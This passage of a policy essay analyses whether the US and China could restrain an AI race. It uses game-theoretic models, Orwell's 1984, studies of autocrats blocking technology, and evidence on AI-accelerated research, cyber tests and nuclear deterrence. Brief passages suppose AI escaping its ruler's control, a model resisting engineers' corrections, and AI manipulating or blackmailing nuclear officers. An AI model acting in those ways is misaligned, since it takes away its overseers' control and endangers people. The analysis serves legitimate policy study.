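The political measures are available now, but Patell and Guest don't think any of them would be enough alone. Even a strong law could fail because of its wording. A 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not have covered an attack by AI, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

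Training AI to refuse to help with conquest would be a stronger restraint if it worked, because it would remove the option altogether. But the refusal would have to survive in every later model, including those that AI helped to design. A model built so that nobody could ever change its principles would also be dangerous, because it would resist engineers' attempts to correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong. China would also need proof that the United States was not hiding another powerful AI.

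Keeping chips abroad looks more practical. An ordinary deposit has to be returned at some point, and an aggressive leader could wait until then. Chips wouldn't have to be returned, because the United States could use them over the internet while they stayed in a country it didn't control. This arrangement would also correct the fault in Baruch's sequence, since the stronger side would put something at risk first. But the deposit would have to be enormous, because a sum that seems ruinous today may be trivial to an economy run by superintelligence. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would currently accept anything like this.

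They are more hopeful about such promises if the follower isn't sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Take again the follower that attacks when it sees more than a 30 percent chance of losing its independence. If it is certain that the leader will gain the advantage, it will hold back only if it believes the chance of the leader abusing it is below 30 percent. Now suppose it sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the leader would get it if so. The leader then only has to persuade the follower that the chance of abuse is below 75 percent, which a few imperfect measures might achieve. The promise also might not have to last forever if the follower expected to catch up.

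A leader has good reason to commit itself to restraint early, because as its lead grows, rivals will have less doubt about what it could do to them and the leader will have less reason to bind itself. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other such a commitment in what they have published about their 2026 talks.

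## The view that rulers stop once they are secure at home

Plans to hold states back by treaty, sabotage or a commanding lead assume that governments want more AI until something stops them. Another view is that rulers mainly want to stay in power, so they want only enough AI to control their own people unless outsiders threaten them. They may even dislike further progress, because new technology can upset the arrangements that keep them in power. If every major state had rulers like this, and no state could conquer another, AI development might stop everywhere without a treaty.

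### Orwell's three superstates

The best-known picture of such a world is in George Orwell's *1984* (1949). Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, have been at war for 25 years, but even two of them together cannot beat the third. They fight only in distant border regions. Their armies still use tanks and machine guns, and warfare has hardly changed for thirty or forty years.

Orwell gives the explanation in a forbidden book that his hero reads. A ruling group falls only if foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt against bad government, a discontented middle group pushes it aside, or it loses the will to rule. Since conquest has become impossible, the rulers need to worry only about dangers at home, including technology. Machines could make everyone comfortable, and comfortable people would learn to think and then see that they didn't need their rulers. The rulers therefore waste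 the surplus on war and tolerate invention only when it helps the army or the police.

The rulers of Orwell's superstates still can't neglect their weapons completely. Orwell says they must stay "at the same low level of military technique as their rivals", and that more advanced countries would dominate a backward one. Keeping old weapons is safe only because every superstate does it. If one began to improve its weapons, the others would have to follow, however firmly they controlled their own people.

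The standstill depends on four conditions:

| Condition | In the novel | Why the standstill needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No possible conquest | The three states are evenly matched, with oceans, distance or a huge population to protect them | A state that could lose a war would have to keep improving its weapons |
| Self-sufficient economies | Each state finds almost everything it needs at home | States that needed each other's resources would have something to fight for |
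| Similar regimes | The three ideologies are "barely distinguishable" | A freer or richer rival would show people that they could live better |
| Closed information | Ordinary citizens never meet foreigners, except prisoners of war, or learn their languages | People who could compare countries might stop believing their rulers |

The United States and China don't meet the last three conditions. Chinese companies still want American chips, the two political systems are very different, and AI research crosses the border in published papers and downloadable models. Whether either country could conquer the other with better AI is harder to say.

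Orwell's rulers also haven't really chosen to stop. They still employ scientists to look for ways of reading minds and of killing several hundred million people without warning. The scientists make no progress because a society that punishes independent thought no longer produces people who can do research. Rulers with advanced AI might not have this problem. They could forbid independent thought and let software do the research, so their weapons programmes wouldn't stall for lack of researchers.

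The novel also depends on a truce. In the 1950s the great powers drop hundreds of atomic bombs, realise that a few more would destroy organised society, and stop without any agreement. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, the economist Bryan Caplan calls this probably the least plausible part of the story, because leaders reckless enough to start a nuclear war would suddenly have to become cautious, and their colleagues would probably denounce the first one to suggest a ceasefire. An unspoken truce on AI would be even harder to reach, because AI progress has no moment as unmistakable as the destruction of a city.

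Caplan finds more truth in the idea that a regime safe from invasion can survive while backward. North Korea has fallen far behind the rest of the world, but its nuclear weapons let the Kim family ignore foreign opinion about how it rules. This example supports only part of the thesis, because North Korea has kept developing missiles and warheads since its first nuclear test.

Soon after Hiroshima, Orwell had imagined a world like this in his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (on the Orwell Foundation's website). He foresaw "two or three monstrous super-states", each able to kill millions of people in seconds. He thought power would keep concentrating in fewer states unless somebody invented a way of fighting that didn't need huge industrial plants. The most powerful AI resembles the bomb in this respect, because it needs huge data centres. Oxford University Press's *George Orwell and the origin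 of the term 'cold war'* (2015) notes that the essay was apparently the first to use "cold war" for conditions after 1945. Orwell meant the permanent hostility between an unconquerable state and its neighbours.

Orwell may not have believed that such regimes would last. In the novel, a senior official of the ruling Party says he helped write the forbidden book. A reader quoted in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 5* points to Orwell's essay on the political writer James Burnham, in which Orwell expected the Soviet regime to destroy itself and wondered only how. The standstill in *1984* is therefore better read as a thought experiment than a forecast.

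### Rulers who block technology

Some real rulers have tried to keep new technology out. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to explain why several nineteenth-century governments resisted railways and factories that would have made their countries richer. New technology gives a ruler more income to tax, but it can also make him easier to remove, which they call the political replacement effect.

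New industries may endanger the ruler by enriching a class that wants power for itself, or by moving unrest to places where he doesn't expect it. Suppose he has 100 police units and knows that only two of his ten provinces are dangerous. He can put 50 units in each of those two. If factories then change who is angry and where, he has to spread the units over all ten provinces, with 10 in each.

In the model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology or block it. His people then find out how much it would cost to replace him, which depends partly on luck, and decide whether to do it. A new ruler always adopts the technology. The model uses three main quantities:

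| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Output with the new technology, as a multiple of output without it | 1.2 |
| μ | The ruler's advantage over a challenger if he adopts | 0.1 |
| γ | How many times larger that advantage is if he blocks | 4.5 |

A ruler who adopts the technology stays in power with probability ½ + μ. A ruler who blocks it stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), where the last term is the growth that people could gain by replacing him. (Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.) Because the ruler taxes output, staying in power is worth α times as much to him if he adopts. He therefore adopts if

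α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

With the values in the table, adopting gives him a 60 percent chance of staying in power and a score of 1.2 × 0.6, or 0.72. Blocking gives him a 75 percent chance and a score of 0.75, so he blocks, and his country misses out on a 20 percent rise in output. These values fit the paper's assumptions, which require only that α is above 1 and γ is at least 1. With this α and μ, a ruler blocks whenever γ is above 4.2.

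Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign power that may invade once, and a successful invasion costs the ruler everything. Two more quantities describe the threat. The invader's technology is δ times as advanced as the ruler's was before he made his choice, and φ measures how dangerous the invader is at a given level of technology. The ruler escapes conquest with probability 1/(φδ) if he blocks and α/(φδ) if he adopts, with a maximum of 1 in both cases. When the threat is large enough for both to be below 1, he adopts if

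α(½ + μ) × α/(φδ) ≥ [½ + γμ − (α − 1)] × 1/(φδ)

If φδ is 2, the threat reverses the ruler's decision:

| | Adopts | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving at home | 60% | 75% |
| Score without a foreign threat | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Chance of escaping conquest | 60% | 50% |
| Score with the threat | 0.432 | 0.375 |

A far smaller threat would have been enough to make the ruler adopt, because he was close to indifferent before the threat appeared. Once φδ passes about 1.04, he faces a 4 percent chance of conquest if he blocks and none if he adopts, so he does better to adopt.

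Some rulers would block the technology even under a severe threat. If γ were 6, a ruler who blocked would have a 90 percent chance of surviving at home. With φδ at 2, blocking would score 0.45 and adopting 0.432, so he would accept an even chance of conquest to avoid the added danger from his own people if he adopted. In the model, a 20 percent improvement in technology raises the chance of escaping conquest by at most a fifth, which doesn't always make up for the added risk at home. A technology that gave a decisive advantage would protect its owner much better.

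### Two such rulers side by side

The paper treats the foreign threat as given, but in an arms race each ruler is the other's threat. Its formulas can be extended to two identical rulers who start level. Suppose φ is 1, so that an invasion can succeed only if the invader has better technology. If one ruler adopts and the other blocks, the one who blocks has a one in six chance of being conquered. One ruler's scores are then:

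| | Rival blocks | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler blocks** | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| **Ruler adopts** | 0.72 | 0.72 |

This is a trust dilemma, and a standstill like the one in Orwell's novel is one of its equilibria. But each ruler has to be at least 76 percent sure that the other will block too. Their restraint would also deprive both populations of the extra output.

The table leaves out any gain from conquest. A ruler who adopts alone has a 60 percent chance of surviving at home and a one in six chance of conquering his rival, so he has about a 10 percent chance of doing both. If the conquered state is worth more than 30 percent as much to him as his own, he does better by adopting alone than under mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Orwell avoids this by making the superstates self-sufficient and so alike that they have nothing to gain by conquering each other.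 Great powers that want markets, territory or influence would find mutual restraint much harder to maintain.

### Why a fully secure ruler might carry on

Complete security at home can make a ruler more willing to adopt new technology. The next table keeps α at 1.2 and γ at 4.5, removes the foreign threat and varies only μ, the ruler's advantage over challengers:

| μ | Chance of staying if he adopts | Chance of staying if he blocks | Scores (adopt, block) | Choice |
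|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 52.5% | 0.66, 0.525 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 75% | 0.72, 0.75 | Blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.84, 1 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 1.08, 1 | Adopts |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.2, 1 | Adopts |

A weak ruler adopts because his people will probably throw him out if he denies them growth. A ruler in the middle blocks because he is fairly safe now and could lose that safety by adopting. With these values, the middle range runs from about 0.09 to 0.33. Once μ reaches 0.5, nobody can remove the ruler after he adopts, so he takes the extra income.

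This weakens the hope that AI will make rulers content to stop. A surveillance system that found plotters early would raise μ. It would also ease the problem of the ten provinces by showing the ruler where new unrest was starting, so that he wouldn't have to spread his police so thinly. Both effects would make him fear the next technology less and remove one of his reasons to block it.

AI could also have the opposite effect. A regime might be secure only with the AI it already had, and a stronger model might help its opponents or a general who wanted to take over. Blocking that model would then protect the ruler much more than adopting it would, as is the case when γ is high. Whether he stops depends on how safe he expects to be after the next advance, as well as how safe he is now.

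The Ottoman and Chinese empires stagnated under governments that seemed secure, which might suggest that entrenched rulers do stop pursuing development. In the 2002 version of *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they looked, and that opponents often deposed and beheaded Ottoman sultans. That fits their model, but the model is hard to test because one can always argue that a stagnant regime was insecure. Acemoglu and Robinson describe their reading of the nineteenth century as speculative.

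A secure ruler keeps adopting new technology only because he wants more income. Some benefits of power, such as rent from land or the pleasure of giving orders, don't grow with technology. Acemoglu and Robinson find that a ruler with more of these benefits is more likely to block new technology. At μ = 0.4, for instance, he would go back to blocking it if he valued them at more than four fifths of his tax revenue. Orwell described the rulers in *1984* as less greedy than earlier tyrants and hungrier for pure power. A ruler who cared only about keeping office would block at μ = 0.4, and at μ = 0.5 he would have no reason either to adopt or to block.

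The model also leaves out a danger that matters a great deal for AI. Its technologies can help people to remove the ruler, but a railway can't remove him by itself. A ruler who was safe from every human rival might still lose power to an AI that he couldn't control. The model can be extended to include this danger. Suppose that a fully secure ruler would lose everything if he lost control of the new AI, and that he avoids this risk by blocking it. The highest risk he should then accept is:

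| What the ruler wants | Without a foreign threat | With a foreign threat (φδ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Power and income | 17% | 31% |
| Only to stay in power | 0 | 17% |

The ruler who wants only to stay in power best fits the original thesis. Without a foreign threat, he would refuse an AI that carried even a small risk of escaping his control. Thorbecke expects much the same instinct from the Chinese Communist Party. But under a foreign threat, even this ruler would accept a risk of up to one in six. As in Tan's model, he would have still less reason to stop if he expected his rival to build an equally dangerous AI anyway.

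### Caplan's dilemma

To stay secure, a regime also has to survive its leader's death. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan asked whether a totalitarian regime, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, could last indefinitely. Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lost a war after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that such states have usually fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession.

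Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. It outlasts its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, and they are more likely to lose faith if they know how people live in freer countries. Keeping foreign ideas out would be the simplest remedy, but in extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a regime with open rivals can't do this without falling dangerously behind them. It has to let its future leaders learn from abroad, and what they learn may turn them against the system.

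A small difference in the rate of progress is enough to create this problem. If a closed state's technology improves by 1 percent a year and an open rival's by 3 percent, the rival will be about twice as advanced after 35 years. A regime might leave that problem to later rulers, but in AI the same gap could open within one leader's time in office. If the rival's capability doubled every year and the closed state's every eighteen months, the rival would be twice as capable after three years.

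Closing a country can also make its government worse at making decisions. Orwell makes a version of this argument in *1984*, where he writes that the risk of losing wars had once forced rulers to respect facts. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a related problem inside dictatorships. Repression makes a dictator safer now but gives him more to lose later, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence. They are then less able to prevent a disastrous mistake. Tightening control at home could therefore make a regime weaker abroad.

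Both problems would matter much less under a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind and whose people would have no freer country to compare it with. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent. The charity thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. It also thinks closer cooperation between states could help prevent other catastrophes, and isn't sure how to weigh that benefit against the danger of tyranny.

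Caplan's argument is a problem for anyone who wants an international authority to enforce restraint in AI. Rivalry pushes governments to develop AI, but it also limits how closed and badly run they can become. An authority strong enough to end the rivalry might remove both pressures. But a treaty could give inspectors only the power to count chips and check data centres. Countries would then keep their own governments, and people could still compare theirs with others. Caplan's warning applies much more to an authority with its own army and police.

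AI might also let a regime escape the dilemma without a world government. Caplan himself said the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours points out that better lie detection could help a regime promote only true believers. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks automated monitoring of public places and the internet could make regimes far more stable than older ones. He adds that encrypted messages and other technologies also help people resist, so the balance could still move towards freedom.

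The harder part for a closed regime would be keeping up with its rivals. Until now, such regimes have needed scientists and engineers who could read foreign work and argue with each other. If AI could do most of the research, the regime could let its software study everything published abroad while its citizens saw none of it. An AI adviser might also give a dictator bad news that an official would be afraid to report. But frightened officials would probably decide how to train it, and they could train it to flatter him.

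China shows that a one-party state with heavy censorship can stay within months of the leaders in AI. This doesn't settle whether a sealed country could do the same, because Chinese companies have kept up partly by learning from American models and by sharing their own. A sealed country would have to copy foreign models in secret or do without them. It would depend even more on its own AI for new ideas, and no country has yet tried to compete that way.

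## Does falling behind mean defeat?

A ruler who was secure at home could tolerate a rival with better AI if he lost only some income and influence, but not if the rival could then dictate terms to him. Aschenbrenner's case for racing, Katzke and Futerman's reply, and the proposal for mutual sabotage all assume a lead that large. If a lead is worth much less, a follower has less reason to match it and a leader has less to gain by breaking a promise to hold back. In Tan's model, nobody wants to deploy first once the follower gets half the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

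People who expect a decisive advantage usually have four routes in mind: AI that speeds up AI research, faster economic growth, cyberattack, and a way to find or stop a rival's nuclear weapons. The first two would widen a lead, and the last two would let the leader use it against a rival.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become very large if the leader's AI did much of the work on its next model. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed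 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. That range matters a great deal in a race. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and speeds up, while the follower continues at the old pace for a year:

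| Leader's pace, as a multiple of the follower's | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 18 |
| 2.9 | 29 |

The follower would probably speed up too, since its own models would reach the same level six months later. If the speedup doubled each side's pace, the lead would stop growing at 12 months of progress at the old pace, instead of reaching 18. It would keep growing only if each improvement sped up the next.

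Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that could happen very quickly (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She reasons that progress comes from better algorithms as well as more compute, and that only progress on algorithms has sped up. For overall progress to have doubled, AI must have made the search for better algorithms two to three times as fast. That search also needs experiments, and if they matter as much as researchers' labour, it speeds up by only the square root of the speedup in labour. The labour must then have become four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first and then need ever more help to keep up the same pace.

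Her calculation contains two brakes on a runaway lead: ideas get harder to find, and experiments need chips. The shortage of chips may hurt a follower more. In the same formula, a country with equally good researchers but a quarter of the computing power for experiments finds improvements half as fast. American export controls could therefore do more to preserve a lead as AI takes over research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

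METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with a Chinese rival, and mostly on tasks with clear answers. Its estimate makes a fast-growing lead in AI much more plausible than it looked a year ago, but it is not evidence about whether such a lead would win a war.

### Faster economic growth

If AI could do most of the work that people do, the country with the best AI might outgrow its rivals and then outspend them on weapons. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would take about 12 years to become twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 4 percent. At 30 percent, it would take about three years. AI has not yet pushed growth in the United States or China anywhere near that rate.

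Even a very rich country needs factories and time to turn its money into weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robots that could build them have improved more slowly than AI models. Better robots would weaken this objection.

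A larger economy also doesn't let a state conquer a neighbour that has nuclear weapons. India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's, and India still can't invade without risking its own cities. Economic growth therefore leads to domination only if the richer state can also neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons.

### Cyberattack

A model can attack computers without waiting for factories. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks of this kind had a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run:

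| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. At the newer model's median cost, an attacker could try 10,000 such networks for about $1.7 million in computing, less than the price of many single missiles. Eight months earlier, no model had completed even AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

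The test was easier than a war because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, but a government attacking with its own model would do the same. Real systems have also proved harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the older of the two Astra models on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones.

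OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest level, and AISI agrees that its results support that rating. A model qualifies if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, even if it can't break into everything.

An army may also have defenses that a company lacks. It can isolate its most important computers, fall back on radio and paper, and repair what an attacker damages. Defenders may fix a flaw soon after the first attack reveals it, so an attacker would need to hit everything that mattered at once and follow up before the army recovered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars involving states that are good at them. But that record comes from human hackers, and a model that costs $168 per network could attempt far more attacks at the same time.

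Defenders can use AI too, but a follower's defenders have to use a weaker model. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so followers were catching up, but AISI warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether they could match the latest jumps in ability.

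The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete reliably, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, the same lead would allow tasks 3.3 to 7.9 times as long.

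A leader in AI might not keep a hacking ability to itself for long. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks. AISI thinks that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any good general model that a country builds will also be good at hacking. However, both companies are American and have similar access to chips.

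### Finding or stopping nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead in AI would be decisive. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still destroy several of an attacker's cities after being attacked. A country leading in AI would have to remove that capability before it could safely invade.

AI might help it do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better analysis of intelligence could reveal the positions of submarines and mobile missiles, and swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy them or their command posts. A leading state might also use AI to build much better missile defences.

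In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that none of this is likely to work reliably enough. The threatened state has many ways to respond, even without advanced AI. It can build decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks, and choose hiding places by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

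The arithmetic also favours the defender. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles with one warhead each, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each of them:

| Chance of destroying each missile | Expected survivors | Chance that no warhead arrives | Same, if defences stop 90% of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

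An attacker that could destroy 99 percent of the missiles and shoot down 90 percent of the rest would still have about a one in ten chance of losing a city. It also couldn't be sure of those figures. As Fearon stresses, nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force, and a simulation depends on assumptions that only a real war could test.

The table assumes that each missile succeeds or fails independently. But an attacker who found a single flaw in the command system might stop every launch at once. Fearon proposes isolating the system completely. He offers no defense against an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the officers inside it, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

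*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might fail because armed forces change so slowly. It gives the example of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines. Shipbuilders formally began the first one in 2020 and plan to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI produced several decades' worth of progress in submarine detection in just a few years, the navy couldn't redesign the submarines in time. But a state under threat could add decoys, move missiles more often or hide more warheads without waiting for a new submarine. The danger is greatest if an advance exposes all of a state's forces at once and the state doesn't notice.

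Some ways of restoring deterrence would make an accidental war more likely. A government that feared losing its missiles might prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let software make part of the decision because people were too slow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that faster warfare could lead states to delegate nuclear launches to AI. A lead in AI could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war without giving anyone victory.

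Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would risk its own destruction to defend. Pakistan's bombs protect it from conquest, but they don't give it India's markets or influence. China could be safe from invasion and still lose a contest over trade, a disputed island or the loyalty of smaller countries. A state that was behind in AI but had a secure second strike would face losses of that kind, and would have much less reason to panic.

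This also weakens Tan's assumption that waiting protects a nuclear power but not an AI power. If Fearon is right, the follower keeps its nuclear deterrent whoever wins the AI race, though it would still suffer if the leader lost control of its AI.

### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in AI would let the first country to reach it dominate all the others, as advocates of racing often imply. They imagine a series of capability levels, in which a country with AI at level 30 might defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, being first would matter much less than being far ahead.

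They think a country would struggle to get that far ahead. Extra chips and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. Followers can also distil the leader's model or steal it. Most people put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where level five would stop the best-equipped foreign spies. A follower could also use sabotage to slow the leader down.

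If a leader's AI suddenly began improving itself, the leader might advance faster than rivals could steal or copy its work. But this would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI, as Katzke and Futerman argued, and then no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of these arguments is conclusive. For example, a leader might use its AI to secure its laboratories, and better algorithms could give it large gains without more chips.

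They combine these doubts with the dangers of racing. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if competition prevents a company from stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the effect of their arguments in three sets of illustrative payoffs:

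| One state's payoff | The case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the best choice in every case, but this is only barely true. In the last column, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains nothing by racing. If the rival races, however, racing gives the state 1 and restraint gives it 0, so a state with even the slightest doubt still does better to race.

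Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own argument supports a larger change to the payoffs. They write in a footnote that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if winning brings no decisive advantage, yet the table still gives holding back alone a value of 0. If it were worth 0.5, and racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would do better to hold back once it was more than 50 percent sure that its rival would too. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, which would raise the value of joint restraint and lower the trust it requires.

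### Why a mistaken belief is enough

A government decides whether to race before it knows how much a lead is worth. In the trust dilemma, expecting a rival's lead to be ruinous raised the confidence that a state needed in its rival from 50 to 90 percent. Most governments would be somewhere in between:

| Chance that a rival's lead would be ruinous | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
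| 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% |

A 25 percent suspicion has more than half the effect of certainty, so Fearon could persuade most officials in Washington and Beijing that he was probably right and still not change what they did.

Governments have misjudged who was ahead even with weapons that are much easier to count than AI. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states will reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because they can't count it and often misjudge its abilities.

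Secrecy makes this worse. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A Chinese analyst who reads the public version learns that AI research is speeding up and that the strongest evidence is hidden, and may well assume the worst.

Like Mueller, Miles Brundage warns that a belief alone could start a war, for instance if a state thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A government can also create the race it fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, because researchers still moved between the two countries and companies gave away many leading models. They worried that if the United States started racing, China would think it had to race too.

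### Powers that accepted a rival's rise

States have sometimes let a rival overtake them without fighting a major war, as Britain did with the United States. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and Britain agreed. In 1901 it gave up its claim to a share in any canal across Central America, and it later brought most of its warships home from the region. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's.

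Britain had good reasons to give way. Germany was much closer and was building a fleet in the North Sea, while the United States showed no sign of wanting to invade the British Isles. The British also saw that Canada would be very hard to defend. They lost influence in the Americas, but they didn't expect to lose their independence.

The Soviet Union gave up far more. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet state broke up at the end of 1991. It had fallen well behind the West in computing and wealth, but it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so Gorbachev could retreat without fearing conquest. The Soviet retreat is the best historical support for Fearon's argument that a nuclear power can safely fall behind.

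Rulers may draw a different lesson from the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev avoided a war with the West, but the Soviet Union broke up and he lost office. Xi told party officials in 2012 that the Soviet party had lost its convictions and its control of the army, and that nobody had been man enough to resist. A leader who thinks like that may try to keep up with a foreign rival because he fears losing power at home if he falls behind.

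Peaceful cases are also the minority in the best-known count, from the political scientist Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison examined 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and judged that 12 ended in war. The American rise and the Cold War were among the four exceptions. His choice of cases is open to dispute, but the count is a reason not to treat Britain's behaviour as normal.

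Like Britain and the Soviet Union, the United States and China are each well protected against invasion. Unlike Britain, they have no nearer and more dangerous enemy to push them together. Change could also come much faster. Britain had decades to watch American power grow and to learn that it could live with the result. A government that expected a rival's AI to become decisive within a year or two would have to choose between racing and accepting the rival's lead before it had any such experience.

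## Can a secret advance be detected and answered in time?

A government that would accept a rival's small lead might still refuse to hold back if the rival could secretly turn it into a large one. Its decision then depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to act between a rival's secret breach of an agreement and the point when the breach becomes decisive. Suppose a rival that breaks a pause needs twelve months to get decisively ahead. If inspectors take eight months to detect the breach and the other government takes three more to restart its own programme, the government responds with one month to spare. If the rival needs only ten months, the same response is a month late.

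### What inspectors give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because the inspections that would prove compliance also reveal too much. Someone who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns things about the base that would help in an attack. They think fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side look.

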